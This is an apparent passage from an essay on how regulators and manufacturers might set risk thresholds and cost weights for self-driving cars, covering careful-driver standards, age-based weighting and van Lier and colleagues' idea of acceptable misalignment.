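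The UN's comparison with a competent and careful driver resembles the test in British traffic law. Reed and colleagues explain that driving in the UK is careless if it falls below what one would expect of such a driver and dangerous if it falls far below. Courts apply this standard to one person's conduct after the event, whereas a manufacturer has to turn it into numbers beforehand. Most drivers have never considered, for example, whether a careful driver would slow down for a 1% chance that someone is standing behind a van.

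Proposed guidance on the UN rules would leave manufacturers to decide how to determine and apply the standard. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they would have to explain their approach, but no single approach would count as better than another. In May 2026, the engineering association SAE proposed in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that frequency and severity be used to judge whether a flaw in the system is an unreasonable risk. This is the usual definition of risk, but it sets no threshold for when a risk becomes unreasonable.

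Because traffic rules can't cover every situation, Reed and colleagues propose that public bodies, with input from citizens, define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores a car's options. It could differ between regions and change over time. Manufacturers would no longer choose the formula, and voters could object to it. A minister would also have to publish a figure for how much delay is worth a given risk of injury, which may be why governments have preferred standards based on a careful driver. Reed and colleagues would still let manufacturers vary their cars according to "brand values". That seems harmless for comfort, but manufacturers shouldn't be able to choose the level of risk for pedestrians.

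### When people favour the young

The values people express conflict with the rules most clearly over age. In the choice experiment by Gros and colleagues, participants tended to spare younger people. The German commission and the EU regulation both forbid a car from acting on this preference when it must endanger one person or another.

Engineers could delete the age weight from the formula, but the other weights might still reflect people's preferences about age. If the children in a survey's scenarios were usually blameless, for example, part of people's wish to protect them would be counted in the weight on responsibility. Leaving age out of the questions doesn't solve this, because participants may imagine an age for the victim. It is better to vary age independently of the other factors, estimate its weight and then remove it.

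The rules allow cars to take some account of age. Under the EU regulation, cars should pay special attention to children and prams in car parks, and should consider road users' vulnerability when avoiding a collision. So a car may, and sometimes must, be more careful around a child, but it may not sacrifice an adult to save a child.

A single cost matrix can't easily make a car more cautious around children without also making it favor them over adults. Suppose missing a child costs 2,000, missing an adult costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 1. The car then brakes for a possible child at a probability of about 0.05% and for a possible adult at 0.1%, which seems unobjectionable on an otherwise empty street. But if it has to pass between a child and an adult, the same costs make it accept twice as much risk to the adult as to the child.

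A planner can give harm to everyone the same weight and still take extra care around a child, because the child is more likely to run into the road. Physical frailty is harder to deal with. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact, so a formula that accurately predicts each person's injuries would favour the older person. The Munich planner's harm formula ignores age but treats unprotected people separately. This fits the rules fairly well, because riding a bicycle is a role in traffic, while old age is a personal characteristic.

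It is also unclear when a risk counts as unavoidable. A planner distributes risk between people even on an ordinary trip, for example when it compares two paths that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting someone. The German commission and the EU regulation don't give a probability at which the ban begins, so a prudent manufacturer would apply it to every path.

### Acceptable misalignment

If the rules leave so much open, one response is to stop looking for the correct values and ask which mistakes society can live with. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, propose this for robots that keep learning after people start using them. Researchers usually try to bring such a system's behaviour as close as possible to human values, which they call alignment. van Lier and colleagues argue that it can never succeed completely, for four reasons:

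- Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone.
- A short list of values is vague, and a long one contains conflicts.
- Values change over time.
- Engineers may be unable to express them fully in software.

All four apply to a cost matrix. They show that perfect alignment is very unlikely, though not strictly impossible. In practice, a car's decisions will sometimes conflict with what people want, and a close match on average doesn't guarantee that the remaining conflicts are tolerable.

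van Lier and colleagues therefore set three conditions for the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. It must be limited, which depends on how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible, as well as on probability and severity. It must be justified to the people who bear it. And the judgment that it is acceptable must stay open to revision. Their example is a playground, where children will fall whatever the designers do. Soft ground and low climbing frames limit the harm, and hotter summers may force a new assessment because children have burned themselves on the equipment.

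The second condition is the most useful for cars. Van Lier and colleagues point out that people may accept a technology only because they lack information or alternatives, so a company can't conclude from the absence of protests that its threshold is fair to pedestrians.

However, the proposal cannot fully replace learning people's values. Suppose three thresholds all keep deaths below an agreed limit, but one causes 50 times as many needless stops as another. Even if all three are acceptable, the manufacturer still has to pick one. Deciding that engineers have reduced a risk "as far as reasonably possible" also means deciding how much inconvenience a further reduction is worth, which is the trade-off the cost ratio expresses. A limit and a cost matrix work better together, as in the Munich planner.

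Van Lier and colleagues' robots may learn skills that their designers never anticipated, so they want to introduce the robots step by step, as a social experiment that someone can stop, first in public settings and only later in private homes. Most cars are an easier case. If a car's network doesn't change once it is on the road, engineers can test it far more thoroughly beforehand.

To revise a threshold after the cars are on the road, an authority needs counts of both kinds of error. EU rules already require driverless cars to record every detected collision and every start of an emergency manoeuvre. The authority could use these records to estimate how often the cars brake hard for nothing, if someone checks what was in front of them. It would have to collect the data regularly, because the recommended storage holds only about six months of driving before new entries overwrite old ones.
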